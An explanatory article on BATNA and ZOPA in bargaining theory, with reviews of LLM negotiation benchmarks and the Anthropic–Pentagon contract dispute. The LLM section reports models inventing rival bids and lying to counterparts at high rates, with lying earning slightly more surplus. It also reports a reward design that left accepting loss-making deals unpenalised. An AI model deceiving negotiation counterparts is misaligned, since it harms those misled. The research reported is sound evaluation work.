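# BATNA and ZOPA: negotiation theory applied to AI bargaining

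## What BATNA and ZOPA mean and what bargaining theory predicts

In negotiation theory, a party's BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) is its best option if the talks fail. The ZOPA (zone of possible agreement) is the set of deals that leave every party at least as well off as its BATNA would. Both ideas took their present form at Harvard in the early 1980s. Researchers now use them to score negotiations between large language models, and political scientists apply a closely related idea, the bargaining range, to disputes between states.

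Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the term BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) in *Getting to Yes* (1981), a popular handbook on negotiation. They argued that people negotiate to get something better than they could get without negotiating, so they should judge any offer against what they could get without it. Sebenius (2017) notes in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that game theorists had long worked with the same idea, which they called "threat" or "disagreement" points.

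The origin of ZOPA is less certain, and it is unclear who coined the term. Sebenius, a Harvard Business School professor who helped develop the analysis, credits the concept to *Getting to Yes*, Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) and *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), which Sebenius wrote with David Lax. Raiffa called it the "Zone of Agreement", according to *The ZOPA Strategy*, a guide on the management website Think Insights.

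### The definitions, with a price and with several issues

Suppose a small company is negotiating to sell a buyer an exclusive software licence. Another customer has offered $40,000 for it. The buyer could instead pay a contractor $50,000 to build a substitute, which would be worth $5,000 less to the buyer than the original. The seller's BATNA is to sell to the other customer, and the buyer's is to hire the contractor. These alternatives determine each side's reservation value, which is the worst terms it should accept. The seller's reservation value is $40,000 and the buyer's is $55,000, because at that price the buyer does as well as with the contractor.

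Let the seller's reservation price be r_S and the buyer's be r_B. The ZOPA is every price p with r_S ≤ p ≤ r_B, here $40,000 to $55,000. At price p, the seller gains p − r_S over its alternative and the buyer gains r_B − p. These gains always add up to the surplus, r_B − r_S, which is $15,000 here. The price determines only how the surplus is divided. If the contractor cuts the quote to $33,000, the buyer's reservation price falls to $38,000. That is below the seller's $40,000, so the ZOPA is empty and both should walk away.

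The same definitions cover deals of any kind. Let v_i(x) be the value of deal x to party i, and d_i the value of that party's BATNA. A deal lies in the ZOPA if v_i(x) ≥ d_i for every party, and its surplus is the sum of v_i(x) − d_i over all parties. In formal models, the disagreement point is the pair of payoffs (d_1, d_2) that two parties receive if they never agree.

When the parties negotiate over more than one issue, the surplus is no longer a fixed amount. In the failed licence sale, the seller would accept no less than $40,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $38,000. Suppose the seller adds two years of technical support, which would cost the seller $3,000 and be worth $10,000 to the buyer. The seller now needs at least $43,000 and the buyer will pay up to $48,000, so there is a ZOPA. The gain comes from a difference between the parties. *Six Habits of Merely Effective Negotiators*,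 an article by Sebenius, lists other differences that can create gains: a less risk-averse party can insure a more risk-averse one, and an impatient party can take most of the early money while a patient one receives more in total, later.

### How an alternative changes the split

Knowing the ZOPA is not enough to predict where in it the parties will settle. The standard theory goes back to John Nash's 1950 paper *The Bargaining Problem*, which derives a unique solution from a few assumptions. Nash assumes that the bargainers are fully rational and equally skilled, and that no other deal could make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The solution must also treat parties in identical positions identically, must not depend on the scale on which each party measures its utility, and must stay the same if deals the parties would not have chosen are removed. The only rule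 that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains, (u_1 − d_1)(u_2 − d_2), where u is a party's utility from the deal and d is its utility if there is no deal.

When two parties divide a sum of money and care only about the amount, the rule gives each its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Suppose A and B divide 100, and A has an alternative worth 30 while B has none. The surplus is 70, so A gets 30 + 35 = 65. If A's alternative is worth 60, A gets 60 + 20 = 80. Each point added to the value of A's alternative adds half a point to A's share, even if the alternative is poor.

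Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected in *An outside option experiment* that economists were naive to plug outside options into Nash's formula in this way. Suppose A and B are equally patient and would split the 100 evenly if neither could leave. If A threatens to leave for an option worth 30, B can ignore the threat because A would lose 20 by leaving, and A still gets 50. If the option is worth 60, A would leave for it, so B has to match it but has no reason to offer more, and A gets 60. Under this outside-option principle, an alternative sets a minimum for a party's share, and it changes the split only when it is worth more than the party would otherwise get.

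| Value of A's alternative | A's share, alternative as disagreement point | A's share, outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The last column is based on a model of alternating offers, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) set out in detail in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*. The parties take turns proposing a split, and each round of delay multiplies the value of any deal by a factor δ, a little below 1. A responder accepts any offer at least as good as refusing and making the next proposal. If a proposer can get a share x, refusing is worth δx to the responder, so x + δx = 1 and x = 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9, the proposer takes about 53 of the 100 and the responder about 47. As the rounds get shorter, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches 50–50. If one party is more patient than the other, it gets more. If the responder can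 also leave after refusing an offer, an alternative worth 30 changes nothing, because holding out for 47 is better, but the proposer has to concede 60 to a responder whose alternative is worth 60.

Which model fits depends on how A would get the 30. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish three ways talks can fail: a party leaves to take the best alternative elsewhere, an outside event ends the talks, or the deadlock continues. The disagreement point in Nash's formula is what the parties receive during a deadlock or after an accidental breakdown. An outside option is what a party can get only by walking out, and it sets a floor on that party's payoff. In a strike, each side's income during the strike is the disagreement point, while a job with another employer is an outside option.

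In intermediate cases, talks collapse at random at a rate λ and both parties discount the future at a rate ρ. The breakdown payoff then enters the formula with weight λ/(λ + ρ). Suppose the two rates are equal, and after a breakdown A would have 30 and B nothing. The weight is one half, so A's disagreement payoff is 15 and its share is 57.5.

Sebenius draws much the same distinction from a practical perspective. Handbooks often describe a BATNA as the best outside option, independent of the other party. But a sole supplier and its only customer, or a dockworkers' union and the shippers, will probably still be dealing with each other after a refusal. Their best alternative to today's offer may be to keep negotiating and saying no, so it is useful to estimate how much each side loses with every further week without a deal.

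The outside-option principle depends on the bargaining procedure. It assumes that a party cannot leave without first hearing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked found that if a party can leave right after the other side rejects its offer, as in a quick telephone market, several outcomes become possible, and in some of them the threat to leave is credible. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein were also worried that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model.

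Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the two predictions against each other in a laboratory experiment. The prediction that an outside option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it performed well compared with the conventional one. This is good evidence against treating every alternative as a disagreement point, though bargainers with a weak option may also split 50–50 because people like equal splits. An option worth more than half is a better test, because a bargainer who has one does worse by accepting an equal split than by leaving.

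Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) created such cases in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*. Their subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, and about a quarter of the time one bargainer's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total. Subjects still responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts, which Anbarci and Feltovich call a recurring puzzle in bargaining experiments. Both columns of the table are better read as predictions about careful, self-interested bargainers than as forecasts of what people do.

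### Gaining from threats

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to situations in which the parties can choose the disagreement point. Each side first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement. These two threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then bargain from there. Nash proved that the game has an equilibrium and that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement.

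When A and B divide 100 under Nash's rule, A's share is 50 + (d_A − d_B)/2, so it depends only on the difference between their disagreement payoffs, d_A and d_B. Suppose both would get nothing without a deal, and A can take a step that would lower A's payoff by 10 and B's by 30. If A commits to taking that step should talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−10, −30), and A's share rises from 50 to 60. A gains by making its own alternative worse because B's alternative worsens more. A party can therefore gain leverage by improving its own alternative or by damaging the other's.

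All of this depends on the threat being binding. Once talks have failed, A would lose 10 by carrying out the threat and get nothing in return, so B has no reason to pay if it expects A to reconsider. Thomas Schelling had shown with many examples how hard it is to make such commitments in practice, so Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein treat Nash's result as meaningful only where threats are genuine conditional commitments. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties deal with each other repeatedly and can write contracts.

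### Why deals fail inside the ZOPA

In the simple models above, both sides know everything and agree at once. Real negotiators rarely know each other's reservation values, and they have a reason to misstate their own. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this alone can prevent some mutually beneficial deals, whatever the bargaining procedure.

In an example of a type that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein work through, the seller's reservation price is either 0 or 50 and the buyer's is either 10 or 60, with all four combinations equally likely. A deal is possible in three of them, with surpluses of 60, 10 and 10, but not when the seller's price is 50 and the buyer's is 10. The average surplus across all four combinations is 80/4 = 20.

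Suppose a procedure always produces a deal when one is possible. A seller whose true price is 0 could pretend it is 50. Half the time, that seller would meet a buyer whose true value is 60 and sell for at least 50 on average, so pretending would earn it at least 25. To keep this seller honest, the procedure must let it earn at least as much by telling the truth. By the same argument, a buyer whose true value is 60 must also earn at least 25, since it could pretend its value is 10. Each of these types turns up half the time, so the two sides must together earn at least 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 on average. Only 20 is available on average, so any workable procedure must let some good deals fail.

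The general theorem covers a buyer and a seller whose reservation values are private, independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges. Under these conditions, no procedure can simultaneously leave each party at least as well off as without a deal, give neither a reason to act as if it had a different reservation value, and complete every trade that has a surplus. The ranges must overlap because, if the buyer's lowest possible value is known to exceed the seller's highest, a fixed price between the two achieves all three.

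When the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible procedure completes a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. One such procedure is a sealed-bid auction in which the two sides trade at the average of their bids if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller whose value is 40 asks for about 52 and a buyer whose value is 60 bids about 48, so they don't trade even though the ZOPA is 20 wide. About 44% of pairs with a ZOPA fail to trade in this way. These pairs have the least to gain, so the loss in surplus is smaller, about 16%.

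A failed negotiation is thus poor evidence that no ZOPA existed. It also doesn't show that anyone bargained badly, since it may have been in each side's interest to offer less than it was willing to concede.

### Criticisms and replies

Much of the criticism concerns how people use the concepts. Movius and Chango, in *Three Common Misconceptions*, complain that after thirty years people still mistake a BATNA for a number. A BATNA is a course of action, which a party uses to work out its reservation value. This can take several steps. For example, a claimant's BATNA might be a lawsuit that costs $20,000 in fees and has an even chance of winning $100,000. The lawsuit's expected value is $30,000, and the reservation value is lower still if the claimant dislikes risk. Aragaki, in *Things we know and think we know about Batna and Watna*, also reports finding more confusion among scholars and practitioners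 than expected.

Sebenius also corrects some details. A BATNA is very often a deal with somebody else, although the wording in *Getting to Yes* suggests that it cannot itself be a negotiated agreement. Everyone always has a BATNA, because some course of action follows any refusal, even if it is a dreadful one. Sebenius and Lax came to prefer the plainer term "no-deal option".

A more serious difficulty is that parties misjudge their alternatives. If the licence seller wrongly believes that the other customer will pay up to $60,000, it will reject every price in the real ZOPA. If it underestimates what that customer will pay, it may sell for less than it could have got. Sebenius recommends assessing both sides' alternatives before the talks and updating those assessments throughout, because a court ruling or a new bidder can change the alternatives overnight. This helps more with outdated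 information than with inflated expectations. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* reports an experiment in which subjects took a quiz before bargaining. After an easy quiz, which left them further apart on what each felt entitled to, 28% of the negotiations over a small surplus failed, while every pair with a large surplus agreed. The subjects were misjudging what they deserved rather than their alternatives, but this does similar damage when the surplus is small.

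A good BATNA also does not always give a bargainer more power. Sebenius gives the example of someone who, during a disagreement with a spouse, lets slip that an excellent replacement is available. Burning one's bridges worsens the alternative but may still strengthen the bargainer by making the will to fight credible.

Another common complaint is that *Getting to Yes* gives too little advice on hard bargaining over the split. The book introduces BATNA as its answer to what to do if the other side is more powerful, and Sebenius agrees that this makes BATNA look like a last resort for the weak. Alternatives deserve attention from the start, from strong parties as well as weak ones. The merger lawyer Martin Lipton estimated the value of bringing in another bidder early at around 50%, compared with 1 or 2% for better haggling at the end. His figures are rough guesses about company takeovers,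 where rival bidders are unusually easy to find.

Sebenius distinguishes three kinds of refusal for dealing with an opponent who stonewalls. A "tactical no" holds out for a better offer. A "no to re-set" means leaving the table to change the alternatives, for instance by filing a lawsuit in a favourable court, while intending to return. A "final no" ends the negotiation. This reply answers much of the complaint and brings the handbook tradition close to Nash's theory of threats. It also raises the same difficulty, since a party that tries to worsen the other's position has to be believed and has to avoid provoking a fight that leaves both worse off.

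## Experiments with language models as negotiators

Companies have begun to negotiate through LLM agents, which are large language models set up to act for a user. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the firm Pactum for small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Most of the evidence on how well such agents bargain comes from simulations. Researchers who assign both sides' reservation values know whether a ZOPA exists and how wide it is, which outsiders to a real negotiation rarely know.

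### How a test is built

In a typical test, each agent receives a prompt with its role, a description of the item and a private reservation price. The two sides exchange messages and offers for a limited number of rounds, until one accepts, one quits or the rounds run out. If the seller's limit is $60, the buyer's is $100 and they agree on $90, the deal is inside the ZOPA and the seller takes $30 of the $40 surplus, or 75%.

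Over many negotiations, the researchers measure how often the agents close a deal when a ZOPA exists and how much of the surplus each side takes. They also include cases without a ZOPA, where the right result is no deal, so an agent that accepts every offer fails those cases.

Free conversation is hard to score because a remark such as "I could maybe see $80 working" may or may not be an offer. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) separates conversation from formal offers. Its agents can write anything, but a price counts as an offer only if the agent submits it through a dedicated software command, known as a tool call. Agents also use tool calls to accept an offer or quit.

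Most tests give the agent its reservation price. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of exercises adapted from business-school negotiation courses, instead gives each side the value of its BATNA and a formula for valuing possible deals. In the exercises with several issues, the agent has to work out which combinations of terms beat its BATNA.

### TERMS-Bench

When two language models bargain with each other, one agent's good result may reflect its own skill or the other's weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by replacing the opponent with a simulator. Their benchmark, TERMS-Bench, released in May 2026, tested 13 LLM agents on the same 1,800 price negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller.

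For each negotiation, the simulator draws a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed rules with some randomness then determine its offers, acceptances and exits. A language model puts these moves into words but does not influence them. The agent sees only the prices and messages, while the evaluators see everything. There is a ZOPA in 600 of the negotiations, a ZOPA and a counterpart in more of a hurry in another 600, and no ZOPA in the last 600.

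The main score is surplus efficiency, the average share of the surplus that an agent obtains across all negotiations with a ZOPA, counting a failed negotiation as zero. It equals the agreement rate multiplied by the agent's average share when a deal is reached. Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement 99.3% of the time and took an average of 69.9% of the surplus in those deals, so its surplus efficiency is 0.993 × 0.699 = 0.694.

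| Agent | Agreement rate when a ZOPA exists | Surplus share when a deal closes | Surplus efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.699 | 0.694 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.721 | 0.686 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.672 | 0.660 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 99.8% | 0.641 | 0.640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.641 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 0.633 | 0.618 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.611 | 0.606 |
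| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 0.614 | 0.604 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.606 | 0.601 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 97.1% | 0.614 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.535 | 0.531 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.523 | 0.522 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.363 | 0.189 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance to the limit per offer | 99.9% | 0.387 | 0.387 |

GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, did worse than a one-line rule. Every other agent closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so the differences between them come mostly from price. Doubao, for example, closed the most deals but finished near the bottom.

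False agreements, meaning deals struck when no ZOPA existed, almost never happened. Twelve of the models made none in 600 attempts and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. This result is weaker than it looks because the simulator never accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a false agreement can only happen if the agent breaks its own limit. An agent that haggles to the last round without noticing that no deal is possible also gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues separately recorded how often agents recognised that no deal was possible and left, and the models varied on this measure.

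They also examined why good agents fall short of the best possible play against the simulator. Opus 4.6 achieved about 76% of that optimum. First they gave agents the correct probabilities for the counterpart's hidden characteristics, updated each round, which closed 18% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and 1% for Opus 4.7. Then they revealed the actual characteristics, including the reservation price, which closed about 70% of the gap for Opus 4.6 and all of it for Opus 4.7, but hardly any for GPT-4o-mini. The stronger models can exploit a ZOPA they know but have difficulty acting well when they have only a good estimate of it.

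All 13 models took less of the surplus when the counterpart's wording revealed its stance than when the wording was neutral, though the clues should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents conceding too much to a warm counterpart and reacting badly to a pushy one.

In the main test, the outside option is zero for both sides and each agent's prompt states its limit. The test therefore measures whether agents respect a limit and bargain well within it, not whether they can derive a reservation value from a BATNA. A commercial extension tests part of that step by having the agent, as a merchant, calculate its profit from the resale value, costs and quantity and compare it with a payoff for walking away. GPT-4o-mini never broke a stated limit in the main test, but about a third of the deals it closed in the extension lost money. Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the available profit,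 compared with 50% for the best fixed rule.

### Whether agents respond to their alternatives

In *LLM Rationalis*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the sale of a house to test whether models bargain differently when their alternatives change. The seller's limit was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000. Human pairs typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining against a copy of itself, settled at median prices between $225,000 and $228,500.

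The researchers then wrote six scenarios in which one or both sides had a strong or weak alternative and low or high time pressure. When the details of the house were included, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano's stayed between $233,800 and $235,000. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignore leverage.

The printed prompts make that conclusion less secure. The strong seller has a serious prospective buyer and no need to hurry, while the weak seller wants to liquidate the property in a recession, "come what may". Yet both prompts instruct the seller to refuse anything below $225,000. The buyer with several similar houses to choose from and the buyer with no other leads can both pay up to $235,000. If the alternatives had changed, these limits should have changed too. If the agents treat the limits as their reservation prices, their BATNAs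 are effectively the same in every scenario, and Nash's rule would give the same split. The buyers' prompts also set a target of $225,000, exactly the seller's minimum, which may be why so many buyers opened there.

The fixed limits don't fully explain the results, because the scenarios also varied time pressure, and in the alternating-offers model a more patient party gets more even if the ZOPA stays the same. With o4-mini, the median price was lower when the seller was strong ($226,300) than when the seller was weak ($235,000), the opposite of what the theory predicts. A cleaner experiment would be to tell the seller agent that someone else has bid $230,000, leave the limit out of the prompt, and see whether the agent starts refusing $227,000.

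Some of the models made up alternatives. In the basic house sale, Shah and colleagues found that o4-mini invented a BATNA 7% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5%, compared with 3% for people. A language model labelled the tactics, and human annotators agreed with its labels only moderately, so differences this small are uncertain. A seller who convincingly describes another bidder gets some of the benefit of having one.

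Newer models also deceive. According to the automated judges in *PieArena*, Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases and Grok 4 in about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues and 50% in negotiations over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that when only price is at issue, negotiators have little to argue with except claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and quotes from elsewhere. Models that lied more than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus, about two percentage points for a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in lying.

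### Stronger models and human opponents

Recent models seldom accept a deal worse than their BATNA. In *PieArena*, 95 to 100% of the models' results were at least as good as their BATNA. However, this figure excludes models that could not reliably walk away from a negotiation with no ZOPA. Zhu and colleagues had removed these from an initial set of 326.

Liang and Xu compared three tiers of models. In 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts, the weakest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one side 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the top tier. They call such contracts, which fall outside the ZOPA, "individually irrational". Their prompts gave the profit formulas and the odds of high or low demand, so the agents had to do the calculations but did not have to work out which calculations to do.

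A tournament by Bergemann and colleagues shows that whether a model refuses a bad deal also depends on its opponent. Five models played each other in both roles over the same 600 products, 200 of which had no ZOPA, for 15,000 negotiations. When there was no ZOPA, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss 23 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 19 times. The published rates imply that all of these sales were to one of the five buyers, OpenAI's o3. Good results against a mild opponent, or against a simulator that follows fixed rules, may therefore not predict how an agent behaves under pressure.

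The same model, o3, had the best results when a ZOPA existed. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, then conceded faster than any other seller. It took 77% of the surplus and closed 96% of the possible deals. As a buyer, it took 47% of the surplus, more than any other model, although sellers had the advantage of naming the first price. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer. It took 24% of the surplus and closed the fewest deals, 86%, so its quick concessions did not lead to more agreements.

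The more capable model may not always win. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, reports that greater capability raises both the joint surplus and the amount that stronger agents extract from weaker ones. Liang and Xu agree that capability raises the joint surplus, but they find that a model's maker can matter more than its rank in determining its share. Alibaba's top Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when selling to other companies' top models. Capability probably helps on average, but some models' tendency to concede too much outweighs that advantage.

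Results depend heavily on which models are paired, so a company choosing an agent has to guess which one the other side will send. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues analysed this choice as a "meta-game" in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They had models divide a set of items that each side valued in its own way, estimated the meta-game from the results, and identified its equilibria, in which neither side would gain by sending a different model.

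Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 against students finishing a business-school course in negotiation. In a property sale, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus over 68 sessions. It was always the buyer, so part of its advantage may have come from the role. In a job negotiation with several issues, GPT-5 took 46.2% over 40 sessions, but the difference from an even split could be due to chance. The students had recently received extra coaching in this kind of bargaining.

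Results from negotiations between models may not carry over to negotiations with people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and several leading models play the same trading game for more than two players. Groups of people and groups of models earned similar totals, but the models made more conciliatory proposals, which other models usually accepted. People proposed trades in line with norms of fairness and were refused more often.

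### What prompting, tools and training improve

Extra prompting mainly helps weaker models find better deals in negotiations over several issues. Zhu and colleagues added two steps to each round, in which the agent writes down what each side seems to want and then plans its next move. In a job negotiation between two copies of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 75% to 86% of the largest possible surplus, close to the 87% that pairs of students achieved. GPT-5 was already at 96% and gained one point. The added text also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating its own payoffs from 80% to 57%.

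A prompt can also change the split. Liang and Xu told agents how heavily to discount later rounds, and these discounts accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the agents divided the surplus. This fits the theory that more patient bargainers get a larger share. A company can instruct its agent to be more patient than the company itself is, an option that human bargainers lack.

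Tool-based offers improve an agent's reliability more than its negotiating skill. They make clear what the agent has agreed to, and they let software block a bad deal before it becomes binding. The agents in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament had tools and explicit instructions to check their limits, but some still sold at a loss. Liang and Xu consider an automatic profit check necessary for the weaker models.

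Training has so far produced mixed results. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward.

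Imitation roughly doubled the share of the surplus the models took when they closed a deal, but it did not always improve their overall results. Before training, the larger model as a seller closed 97% of possible deals with GPT-4.1 and took 39% of the surplus, for a surplus efficiency of about 0.38. After imitation it closed only 49%. Even with a 68% share, the highest the trained sellers averaged in any price range, its surplus efficiency would have been about 0.34. The smaller model as a buyer improved on both counts, and its surplus efficiency rose from about 0.12 to 0.28.

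Reinforcement learning then undid most of the change. The larger model went back to closing 99% of deals for a 40% share. The smaller model, as a seller facing o3-mini without a ZOPA, made loss-making deals 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation, and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues trace this to the reward. The model earned its share of the surplus from a profitable deal, and zero from either walking away or accepting a deal at a loss, so it had nothing to lose by accepting a bad deal. They propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the reservation price, which seems an easy fix, but they have not yet tested it.

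### Bargaining over real goods

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bargained with real money. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. The employees' agents then posted offers and haggled for a week in an internal chat system without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

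Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and honoured the deals from only one, in which every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each participant had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between the models therefore comes from deals that nobody carried out, though the items were real and participants did not know which version would count. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer.

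Participants rated the fairness of their deals almost identically regardless of which model represented them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. The participants were colleagues who each received $100 from their employer, so the trial provides little evidence about agents facing a hostile trader.

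Unlike most simulations, this market contained real alternatives. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several buyers bid it up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and got $35. The rival bidders gave the Opus agent a better BATNA, though Anthropic does not use that term.

An agent with an assigned reservation value never has to find or assess its own alternatives. The software seller in the earlier example had to find another customer, judge whether the $40,000 offer was firm, and reconsider if it fell through. A simulation that supplies the $40,000 can't show whether an agent would have looked for that customer, trusted the offer too readily, or noticed when it disappeared. *Project Deal* did not fully test these abilities either, because the agents' limits came from interviews of less than ten minutes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to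 the one he already had, not knowing that his alternative was to keep using his own board for free.

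## AI companies and the US government: the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models. The dispute went to court, and the filings made some of the negotiators' emails public. Nobody assigned either side a reservation value, so outsiders have to infer it from what each side said and did. Accounts of the dispute mostly describe bottom lines and alternatives without using the terms BATNA and ZOPA, so applying those terms here is an interpretation.

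### From contract to lawsuit

Anthropic signed a deal worth up to $200 million with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). The military was already using Claude under a policy that barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of the later lawsuits, says that to the company's knowledge the Pentagon had not objected.

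In September 2025, while negotiating Claude's use on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic offered to loosen its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. It argued that an error by Claude in autonomous warfare could kill soldiers or civilians, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with enormous amounts of data about Americans.

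Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the court's opinion that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the new title for the Secretary of Defense), ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. On February 24 he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a company from defence contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to take Claude for its own use. Amodei refused on February 26.

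The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but required it to keep serving the military for up to six months. Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. Five days later the company sued in two courts, because the department had invoked two supply-chain laws and challenges to one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

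### Each side's alternative

The Pentagon's BATNA was to replace Claude with a rival's model. Fortune (2026) reported that by the deadline OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts allowing their models to be used for all lawful purposes, and that xAI had also agreed to some classified work. A Fortune (2026) article published two days earlier noted that the Pentagon had announced in December that it would deploy Google's Gemini models too.

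None of Anthropic's rivals could replace it at once. According to DW, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute. Insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) thought rivals might need months to come close to Claude in warfare. At the time of the ultimatum, an official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

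Hegseth's order for six more months of service covered much of this gap, because the department could start switching without losing Claude. The Pentagon's BATNA was poor in February but much better by autumn. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. The switch took longer than the department had planned, since a removal order of March 6 had allowed 180 days, which ran out on September 2.

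The Pentagon's BATNA also depended on what other companies would accept. If every capable supplier had insisted on Anthropic's two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had nobody to switch to. More than 330 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter urging their employers to take the same position as Anthropic. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on February 27 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested in an interview that most of the field shared Anthropic's red lines. He announced OpenAI's own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

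Anthropic's BATNA was to give up the contract and keep its other customers. Amodei had told the department that it should choose the supplier it thought right, and that Anthropic would help with the handover. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with those other customers. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) points out that Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's biggest investors, are also defence contractors. A ban on all commercial activity could therefore have affected Anthropic's funding as well. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called such a ban "flatly illegal".

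Amodei said the formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement (Fortune, 2026). It barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic nevertheless says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company made this estimate while suing, but even a loss of $2 billion would be ten times the contract's maximum value.

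### What the threats could achieve

Hegseth's two threats would have worked differently. Using the Defense Production Act would have improved the Pentagon's alternative to a deal by giving it Claude without one. Designating Anthropic a supply chain risk would make both sides worse off, since the Pentagon would lose a model it valued and Anthropic would lose far more. Under Nash's theory of threats, a threat of this kind can still bring better terms if it would hurt the other side more and the other side believes it will be carried out.

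Anthropic refused anyway, but the refusal alone doesn't show whether it would ever have traded the exceptions. Suppose, in invented units, that accepting "all lawful uses" would do Anthropic 50 units of harm, counting its principles, staff and reputation, and that a lasting designation would do 60. If p is the chance that the government imposes the designation and the courts let it stand, the expected harm from refusing is 60p. Anthropic should then give in only if p is above 50/60, or about 83%. The refusal therefore fits a company that would have traded the exceptions but expected to win in court as well as it fits one that would never have traded them.

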